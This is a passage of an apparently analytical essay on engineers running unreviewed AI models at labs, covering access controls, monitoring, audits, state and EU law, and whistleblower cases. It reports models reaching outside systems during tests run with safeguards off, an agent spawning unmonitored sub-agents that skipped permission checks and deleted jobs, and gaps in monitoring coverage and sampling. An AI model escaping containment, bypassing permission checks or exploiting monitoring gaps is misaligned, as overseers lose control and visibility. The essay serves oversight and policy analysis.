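More specific evidence appeared in September 2026, when the New York Times reported on internal emails it had seen. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which republished the article, two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added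 no security measures. The break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations came months later.

The emails are good evidence that employees gave a warning and that executives were thinking about the release date. They are weaker evidence that rushing caused the break-ins, since better monitoring might have caught the models only after they got out. The exchange still fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model well, because everyone at OpenAI could see whether a release was late, while missing monitoring was easy to overlook until something went wrong.

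*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some feared executives would put profits first. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

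Two dozen sources are a small part of the two companies' staff, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The companies also have an interest in sounding careful. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of caution than its general promise, because a delay costs money. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that a public failure can make caution more attractive to executives, at least for a while.

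All these reports concern executives hurrying tests that the company had approved, or employees worrying about what executives might do. None describes an engineer running a model without permission. The reports support the assumption that people at AI labs gain from speed, but not the claim that individuals respond by bypassing review. Mills describes a debate in which some people want labs to keep their best models for internal use. If labs did so, such bypasses could become more tempting, because insiders would have more unreleased models to demonstrate and fewer of those models would face a release review.

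### The cost of waiting

Reviewers can also do harm by holding back a system that works. Kalra and Paddock warn that wrongly concluding that self-driving cars are no better than people would "needlessly perpetuate the risks posed by human drivers". Waymo estimates that its cars now prevent one crash causing serious or fatal injury every eight days. If that is right, taking them off the road for a year would lead to about 46 more of these crashes. The estimate is the company's own, but even half that many crashes would be a serious harm.

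Whether delaying release leads to more deaths depends on how strong the evidence already is. Suppose a released system saves one life a week if it is ready and causes four deaths a week if it is not, which gives the same 80% cutoff as before. After one pre-announced success, the probability that it is ready is 64%, and releasing it would cause a net loss of about 0.8 lives a week on average. After five successes out of five, the probability is 95%, and each further week of review means about 0.75 fewer lives saved on average. An engineer with five successes out of five has a strong complaint against slow reviewers, but an engineer who has hidden four failures might make the same complaint.

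Henry and Ottaviani make this argument more formally. They find that society does better by giving the informer more authority when research is expensive enough or delay is harmful enough. An evaluator with more power ignores what the informer loses by waiting and sets a very high bar because someone else pays for the research. The informer then abandons some products that society would want.

However, the informer in their model decides only when to stop testing and ask for a decision. The evaluator sees all the results and can still refuse, whereas an insider who runs a secret trial takes away the evaluator's chance to do either. The model also treats research as expensive but harmless, so it can't justify tests that put bystanders at risk. Henry and Ottaviani's history of American drug regulation gives a reason for caution, because Congress strengthened the Food and Drug Administration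 in 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent had killed about 106 people, and again in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad.

A better argument for the impatient insider is that no amount of testing beforehand can settle whether some systems are safe. Kalra and Paddock accept this for self-driving cars. They recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Such a pilot produces the knowledge an impatient engineer wants and also records the failures. Waymo's cars are the best evidence here that delay can do harm, and the company puts them through a formal safety review before deploying them on public roads.

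## Lab policies and audits: who can run a model before it is reviewed

An engineer can run an unsanctioned trial only if the lab's systems let them use the model, and outsiders know little about who has that access. Delaney and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's 2025 remark that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". The labs' policies are generally clearer about how a company decides to release a model than about which employees may run it before release.

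### Who approves internal use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives the main decisions about risk to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Every three to six months, they approve a risk report and decide what development or deployment may follow. The officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, also approves individual development and deployment decisions. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must also approve the report.

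These rules settle who decides for the company, but they don't specify which employees may run a model before review or whether showing one to a director counts as deployment. They also include no procedure for granting exceptions, but the officer may make "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so an engineer who wanted one would probably have to ask the officer.

Some of the scrutiny comes after staff have started using a model. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed. It also promises to review its past decisions to deploy such models internally. The 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview, by contrast, was a check before use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on that kind of check.

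Checks before internal use matter most for models that a lab never plans to release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes one such model, which the August report calls Model 2. Anthropic intends it only for internal use, and it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic shares with selected partners. Model 2 will not go through a release review, so an engineer who got around its internal review would avoid the only review the model gets.

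OpenAI also approves models before internal use. Delaney and colleagues note that its framework calls for safeguards that withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)" as well as misaligned models. Google DeepMind's framework gives examples of protections for internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. Both companies are worried about a malicious employee or a disobedient model, rather than an engineer who wants to show a director that a model works.

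Microsoft's and xAI's promises deal less directly with staff access. The review Microsoft described in October 2023 applied before a model's first release or downstream deployment, so it would not clearly cover a private run in the office. After the unauthorised changes to Grok, xAI promised checks on employees who edit the chatbot's prompt, which is different from restricting who may run an unreleased model.

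### What each control would do

Many security controls protect a model's weights. In spring 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That makes theft harder, but an engineer can demonstrate a capability without copying the weights, by sending the model instructions through an internal tool as colleagues routinely do. A lab could make its weights nearly impossible to steal and still be unable to stop an authorised user from running an unapproved test.

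Role-based permission, which gives people access according to their job, deals with part of this problem. While Anthropic was reviewing the first version of Mythos Preview, only a small group could run it. This would have prevented an engineer outside the group from demonstrating the model, but not a member, because software can easily check who someone is but not why they are running a model. Delaney and colleagues want labs to report how many people hold each level of access. A regulator would then at least know whether ten people or a thousand could give such a demonstration.

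Senior staff are harder to restrict because they can often change the permissions. Levandowski got past Google's restriction by editing the software. Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate AI research, every leading developer should have controls that bind its staff "up to and including the company's CEO", but says it can't commit to following such industry-wide recommendations alone. That is understandable for measures that would let competitors get ahead, but limiting what a company's own chief executive can do with a model would not obviously put the company at much of a disadvantage.

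Two-person authorisation requires a second person to approve any sensitive action. It would probably do more than any other control to stop a lone insider, provided the second person is independent. If the director who wants to see the demonstration can approve it, the control adds very little. Approvers may also approve requests too readily. Anthropic found that human reviewers, who presumably had no wish to bypass anything, had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

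Compute approval requires someone to agree before a job can use many chips. It could stop an engineer from restarting a paused training run, because a run of that size is hard to hide in another project's budget. It would do almost nothing to prevent the engineer's Thursday demonstration, which might use no more computing power than an ordinary afternoon's work.

A separated test environment has no connection to customers, live data or the internet. It limits the damage if an unsanctioned trial goes wrong, but it doesn't prevent the trial. But a demonstration on invented data is less impressive, so an engineer who wants to persuade a director has a reason to move the model somewhere less protected. The lab therefore also needs permissions that prevent the move.

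### The 2026 test incidents

Separated environments failed several times in 2026 during company-approved tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each said that their models had reached other organisations' systems during evaluations the companies ran without the usual safeguards. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents and describes running without those safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

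Evaluators have a sensible reason to switch safeguards off. If a filter blocks dangerous requests, they learn how good the filter is, not what the model could do without it. But the lab then relies entirely on containment and monitoring, which were not enough in these cases.

These incidents were failures of approved testing, not insider bypasses. Anthropic attributed its incidents to poor operational security and the models' behaviour, and did not suggest that anyone had run the tests without permission. The incidents are still a reason to worry about unsanctioned trials. Delaney and colleagues point out that insiders may use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the safety filters that customers get. An engineer working alone and in a hurry is unlikely to contain such models if whole teams with a plan and a budget could not.

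Anthropic is now building controls to stop its employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". These should help prevent careless mistakes, but whether they would stop a determined employee depends on whether an ordinary user can turn them off.

Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to use a monitor that ends any run that goes outside them. The rule is aimed at models, but having written down the limits of a test would also make it hard for a partner company to claim later that it didn't know them.

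### Finding a trial in the logs

If a lab's records of who ran which model include the engineer's trial, and someone outside the engineer's team checks them for unreviewed runs, the lab may catch the engineer afterwards. It can then withhold credit for the demonstration or punish the engineer for the bypass.

METR, a research group that assesses AI risks, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

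According to thezvi's summary of Anthropic's August report, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which ran without the usual permission checks or any monitoring. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) notes that Anthropic could not confirm its own account because there was no monitoring record. Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters.

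This was probably not an unsanctioned trial, since nothing in these accounts suggests that the employee knew of a missing approval or wanted to prove the agent was ready. But it is good evidence of how such a trial could escape notice, because Anthropic might never have known if the agent had done its work without breaking anything.

Anthropic had a similar case with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The access lasted several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 from an outside tip, not from monitoring. The contractors' aim is unclear, but they were insiders who went beyond their permission.

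Sampling makes unapproved runs easier to miss. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. If a lab checks a random 5% of sessions, an engineer who makes one unapproved run has a 95% chance of escaping notice, and one who makes ten separate runs has a 60% chance.

A lab can search all its transcripts, but getting the search right takes several attempts. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that should have been included. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR, so the prospect of an outside review seems to have helped before METR had read anything. They found a fourth incident, which dated from January, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company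 found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

Those searches were for models that had reached the internet. An unapproved demonstration in which the model behaved perfectly would not have stood out without a list of approved runs to compare it with. Anthropic has a more ambitious plan for when models can do the work of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. It wants to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". This could work well if the AI reviewer has a record of what each person was allowed to do. But Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the AI tools that investigators had used on the records of one 2026 incident "super, super unreliable".

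### A fast approved route

Controls that only block people leave the engineer with the same six-week wait. A lab could also have an on-call reviewer who must answer requests for urgent demonstrations within a working day. The approval would specify the model version, task and audience. It would also restrict the run to a test environment and require the engineer to record every attempt, so that the director would know how many it took to get a successful run.

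Anthropic learned from its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview that a day allows serious checks but is too short to find every problem. A fast approval should therefore allow only a small, contained run and should not count as evidence that the model is ready for anything else.

The route would also need enough reviewers. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the environments in use for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system, and it found problems in more than 10% of them. The freeze was probably the right decision, but a month-long delay would be frustrating for someone who believes their own work is fine.

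Some engineers would use the fast route to avoid the ordinary one. A lab could discourage this by counting how often each team asks to use it. Directors' visits are usually scheduled well in advance, so few demonstrations should be urgent.

### What outside assessors could see

At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, Chan told reporters that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models", Gioino reports. He said models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the evaluations labs publish before a release might not represent how they had used the model. He called missing safeguards "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but did not name any of them.

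Chan is not hostile to the labs, and had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. His remarks fit what both companies have admitted about running tests with safeguards off. But those admissions concern evaluations, and ordinary internal use may be better protected.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August report concerned the risk that models would do serious harm on their own initiative, not the conduct of staff. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's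 methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's view of the monitoring matters most here, because a lab would need much the same records to catch an engineer who runs a model before it is reviewed. METR came to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. thezvi also suspects that Anthropic removed something important from the report's evaluation of the monitoring.

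METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could not check whether the report matched what happened on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says it did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing them. Findings this critical are some evidence that the veto did not soften them much.

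Later assessors will be better placed to do so. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team has. It also gave them company hardware and office space, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

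Giving outside assessors more access does not always mean that the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR's earlier pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (but not Microsoft or xAI) and found that redactions had mostly not hidden anything important to its conclusions.

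Delaney and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that labs should report regularly on the risks of their internal models. A lab would write a report whenever it starts using a system riskier than anything it has released, such as a more capable model or one with fewer safety features. The lab would have 14 days to provide a full update if something invalidated a large part of its earlier safety argument. It would also report every three months, because many small changes can add up to a much riskier system.

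Each report would cover means, motive and opportunity for both AI models and insiders. A lab would have to explain what an insider could do with the model, whether its staff might want to cause harm, and whether access controls and monitoring would stop them. It would also have to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusions.

The question about motive is poorly suited to unsanctioned trials. Security vetting is designed to find people who might steal or sabotage, and an engineer who only wants to demonstrate what a system can do would easily pass. The questions about access and monitoring are much more useful, because a control that depends on permission works the same way on a well-meaning employee as on a malicious one.

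### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical text on internal use. Both require a developer to publish how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own most advanced models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must consider whether its protections are adequate when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

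Neither quoted provision was written with the engineer in mind. The first covers a model that gets around oversight, not a person who does. The duty to consider protections would probably not apply either, because one run for one director is not extensive use.

The laws could still apply to a bypass indirectly, because a developer must follow the plan it publishes. If a lab's plan said that only approved staff would run a model before review, an engineer who broke that rule might put the company in breach. That gives the lab a good reason to enforce the rule, but it also gives the lab's lawyers a reason to leave such specific promises out of the plan, which they can do because the laws set no minimum standard.

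The European Union's rules are less clear. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks from developing and using them, but it doesn't specify whether internal use counts. A Code of Practice adds some detail for companies that have signed it, and defines "use" to include use by the company itself. Signatories must guard against insider threats, including models that commit sabotage or copy themselves out of the company. They must also tell the European AI Office how they have used the model and what security they have in place. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act but can show compliance in other ways.

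An official who read those descriptions would know more about a lab's access rules than the public does. But the Code's examples of insider threats are again theft and sabotage, so a company could meet this duty in good faith without asking whether staff use approved tools for unapproved purposes.

### When practice departs from policy

A policy can only cover the uses its writers anticipated. For almost a year, Anthropic unintentionally ran traffic from outside contractors without its biological weapons filters, because the traffic carried a label meant for internal use. thezvi puts the total at about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off for this traffic, and later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web. It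 has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, and other labs may have similar gaps that they haven't found or disclosed. But anyone relying on the company's written account in February would have believed that filters were running when they weren't. For the same reason, published access rules are good evidence of what a lab intends and could be held to, but weak evidence of what an engineer with a working login can do.

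Audits can narrow that gap if they check whether individual runs were approved. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. A reviewer could sample a few hundred internal runs at random and ask to see the approval for each. If all 300 runs in a sample had one, the rule of three would put the share of unapproved runs below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That estimate would cover only runs the lab had logged, so it would leave out those an insider had worked hardest to hide.

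Delaney and colleagues argue that claims about access controls are strongest when the lab regularly tries to defeat those controls. For unsanctioned trials, the lab would ask a trusted employee to try to demonstrate an unreviewed model to a director, with the security team's agreement but without telling the people who run the controls. If the demonstration went ahead and nobody asked about it afterwards, the lab would learn that its controls can miss an unsanctioned trial, which it could not have learned from its written policy.

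## Reporting a bypass: laws, surveys and dismissals

Colleagues may notice an unsanctioned trial that a lab's controls have missed. Suppose an analyst at a large AI lab in California finds a log entry showing that a manager demonstrated an unreviewed model to a customer. The demonstration went well and harmed nobody. The analyst can't name a law the manager broke but still thinks somebody ought to know about it.

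The analyst could tell a more senior manager, use the lab's hotline, write to the board, or go outside the company to a regulator, an independent evaluator or a journalist. The risk of each option depends largely on whether it would be a protected disclosure, meaning a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. An employer in California can generally dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so the analyst could lose their job over an unprotected report.

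### Who can use SB 53

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees for certain reports, or using contracts and policies to prevent those reports. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes an analyst who tests models for dangerous abilities, but not a finance analyst who found the log entry while checking a computing bill, or a contractor.

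The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. As in the law's reporting rules, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. One demonstration to one customer would rarely come close to posing such a risk.

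The other possibility, that the developer has broken SB 53 itself, is much more useful to the analyst. If the lab's published risk plan promised that no customer would use a model before its release review, the manager may have caused the lab to violate the law. The analyst could report that without arguing that 50 people might have died.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic. This is true of reports of danger, but SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken its rules, even when the risk is not catastrophic.

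An older California law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of state or federal law to a government agency or to someone at work with authority to deal with it. The finance analyst could probably rely on it to report that the lab had broken its published plan. Neither law helps much if the manager broke only an internal rule.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The narrower eligibility matters for unsanctioned trials because almost anyone could witness one, including the salesperson who brought the customer or a contractor who maintains the logs.

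Defenders of the final law could reply that safety staff are best placed to recognise a catastrophic risk, and that the older law already covers everyone else who reports something illegal. This is a reasonable answer for breaches of a published plan, but a poor one for a salesperson who sees a model do something extremely dangerous that no law forbids. The salesperson would have to find a covered colleague willing to make the report.

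### Telling someone inside the lab

SB 53 protects an eligible employee who reports to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The analyst's manager ran the trial, so the obvious person to tell is that manager's boss. Telling the boss may be the quickest way to prevent a repeat, and the analyst might learn that the right body had approved the demonstration. But the boss will know who complained, and may have liked the demonstration or ordered it. Even a boss who takes the report seriously may put a deadline first, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did when two employees warned them about monitoring in 2026.

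SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Some labs had such channels before SB 53. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" when employees criticised it in 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

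Anonymity does little to protect someone who reports a bypass if only four people can see the log, since the manager then has only four suspects. A lab could make anonymous reports safer by letting hundreds of staff see which models people have run and which runs had approval, so that any of them could have noticed the entry.

The board of directors is a better choice than a hotline if the chief executive is involved, because directors can dismiss the chief executive. One of OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's India test when an employee took her aside after a meeting. SB 53 doesn't mention directors among the people an employee may tell, though a court might well decide that a director has authority over everyone at the company.

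Writing to directors can still cause trouble with the managers below them. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. He said that its human resources department had warned him for sending a memo to the board. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak. He said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. This is one side of a dispute, and he had an obvious reason to connect his dismissal to the memo. But if the warning was real, colleagues who heard about it would have learned not to write to the board.

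### Telling a government

SB 53 protects reports made outside the company to California's Attorney General or to federal authorities. It doesn't list the state's Office of Emergency Services, which collects developers' incident reports, so an employee who reported there might have to rely on the older law for protection. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to follow its own plan. The Attorney General probably wouldn't prioritize one harmless demonstration but might prioritize three similar reports from one lab.

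If the lab then dismissed the analyst, SB 53 would make the analyst's lawsuit easier to win than many employment cases. The analyst would have to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The lab would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the analyst anyway for legitimate reasons.

That rule is valuable because motives are very hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove why she was fired, because an executive who objects to a launch may also have broken a workplace rule.

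#### The European rules

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than SB 53. It protects employees in any role, contractors, trainees, job applicants and people who have left. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and concerns a breach. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without plainly violating them. Firms with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. People may also report directly to the authorities, and the European AI Office has an online tool that accepts anonymous reports about AI models.

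A contractor in Paris who found the log entry would therefore be in a stronger position than one in San Francisco. The Paris contractor would still have to connect the demonstration to the AI Act, perhaps by arguing that the lab had let a customer use a powerful model without assessing its risks. The analyst in California could send the same information to the AI Office, but would have trouble using a European directive to contest a dismissal there.

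#### The proposed federal law

No general federal law protects private-sector workers who report a danger that isn't illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety. Federal law has used that standard for government employees for decades, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. The bill would also bar companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

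In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. The amendment also covers contractors. A broad bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals on 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called the defence bill the best chance of bringing such protections to a vote.

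The federal bill would help the analyst if the manager's trial had been dangerous. An employee who had seen OpenAI's models preparing to break out of a test, for example, could have warned the government without working out which statute a breakout would violate. But if the demonstration in the log was an ordinary chatbot answering ordinary questions, the analyst would have neither a violation of the law nor a substantial danger to report. It seems reasonable for the law to leave such a case to the lab, since governments can't investigate every breach of workplace rules.

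### Telling an evaluator or a journalist

Independent evaluators such as METR understand AI models much better than most officials do, and some now work inside the labs. But SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include them. If a lab authorises staff to talk to an evaluator, the analyst is safe only within the limits the lab sets.

An evaluator who received the tip might also be unable to check it. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face attack. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) later asked OpenAI why it had given the two groups data from only a limited period, and whether it had refused them anything they requested. These questions don't establish that OpenAI held anything back. Still, an evaluator who sees only the records a lab provides is unlikely to find a demonstration that the lab doesn't know about.

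Telling a journalist can inform the public but leaves the analyst with the least legal protection. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press. The European directive protects them only in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or when the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. A past trial that harmed nobody would rarely count as an imminent danger.

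Labs have also used contracts to keep people from talking. The exit paperwork that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024 contained a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, and the company backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) quotes their argument that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees "are among the few people who can hold them accountable". They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were still legal.

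SB 53 has since fixed part of this in California by barring developers from enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. But the analyst who wants to tell a newspaper about a legal and harmless trial is still in much the same position as Kokotajlo was.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling "sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety and alignment. The dispute is about how much an employee may tell an outsider, a problem the analyst would also face with an evaluator, although none of the three was reporting an unsanctioned trial.

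OpenAI's investigation reportedly began with a September news article about Astra, a model whose design was said to make its reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal, summarising the Wall Street Journal, writes that the company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team found their chats with Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically.

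#### What the researchers say

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny being the source of the article and say they don't know who was. They add that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit the development of models that people can't monitor.

Each of them describes a different situation:

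- Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says that the company was writing its policies as the investigation went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing.
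- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. By his account, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The access remained. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

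#### What OpenAI says

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that the three researchers had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an evaluator. It also gave NPR a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

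Some evidence supports OpenAI's side. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed that summer's petition on pacing AI development, so criticising its speed wasn't enough to get someone fired. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that it let him say so.

But a company can tolerate criticism in general and still look harder for violations by its most troublesome critics. Even if all three broke a rule, the dismissals could be unfair if OpenAI would have forgiven the same conduct in a colleague who never talked about safety. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI had treated comparable cases, but it has a legitimate reason not to publish employees' records.

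The deleted messages are weak evidence of a leak. People who work with secrets often set messages to disappear as a precaution, and someone leaking designs would want to as well. The deletion mainly makes the dispute harder to resolve, because the lost messages might have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI right.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The timing is awkward, because Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for evaluators on 12 September. But the argument assumes that the information the three allegedly shared was the kind OpenAI had promised to provide. A company can sensibly give METR its incident logs while forbidding staff to send model designs to someone at another organisation. The argument also doesn't fit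 Wang's account, in which the problem was an email inbox.

#### What nobody outside knows

Neither side has made public the specific messages or the rules that OpenAI says the three broke. METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and requested answers by 13 November.

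The Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which may be the wrong term, since the researchers don't claim to have exposed wrongdoing. They say they were doing their jobs and never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. If so, the law's list of approved recipients matters less in their case than whether concerns they raised inside OpenAI contributed to their dismissals.

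The letter's most practical request is for OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed with the recommendations, so a written rule should be possible. It would help honest employees most, because someone who intends to leak already knows that it isn't allowed. The rule could also let staff report a suspected unsanctioned trial to an evaluator the lab has already let into its offices.

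### Do staff know and trust the channels?

The people in these disputes are few and unusual. Thirteen people signed the 2024 letter, and three wrote the one in 2026. Their cases don't show whether an ordinary engineer knows that the hotline exists or would expect a fair hearing from it. Groups that help whistleblowers hear mainly from people who already have a complaint, so they probably overestimate the distrust.

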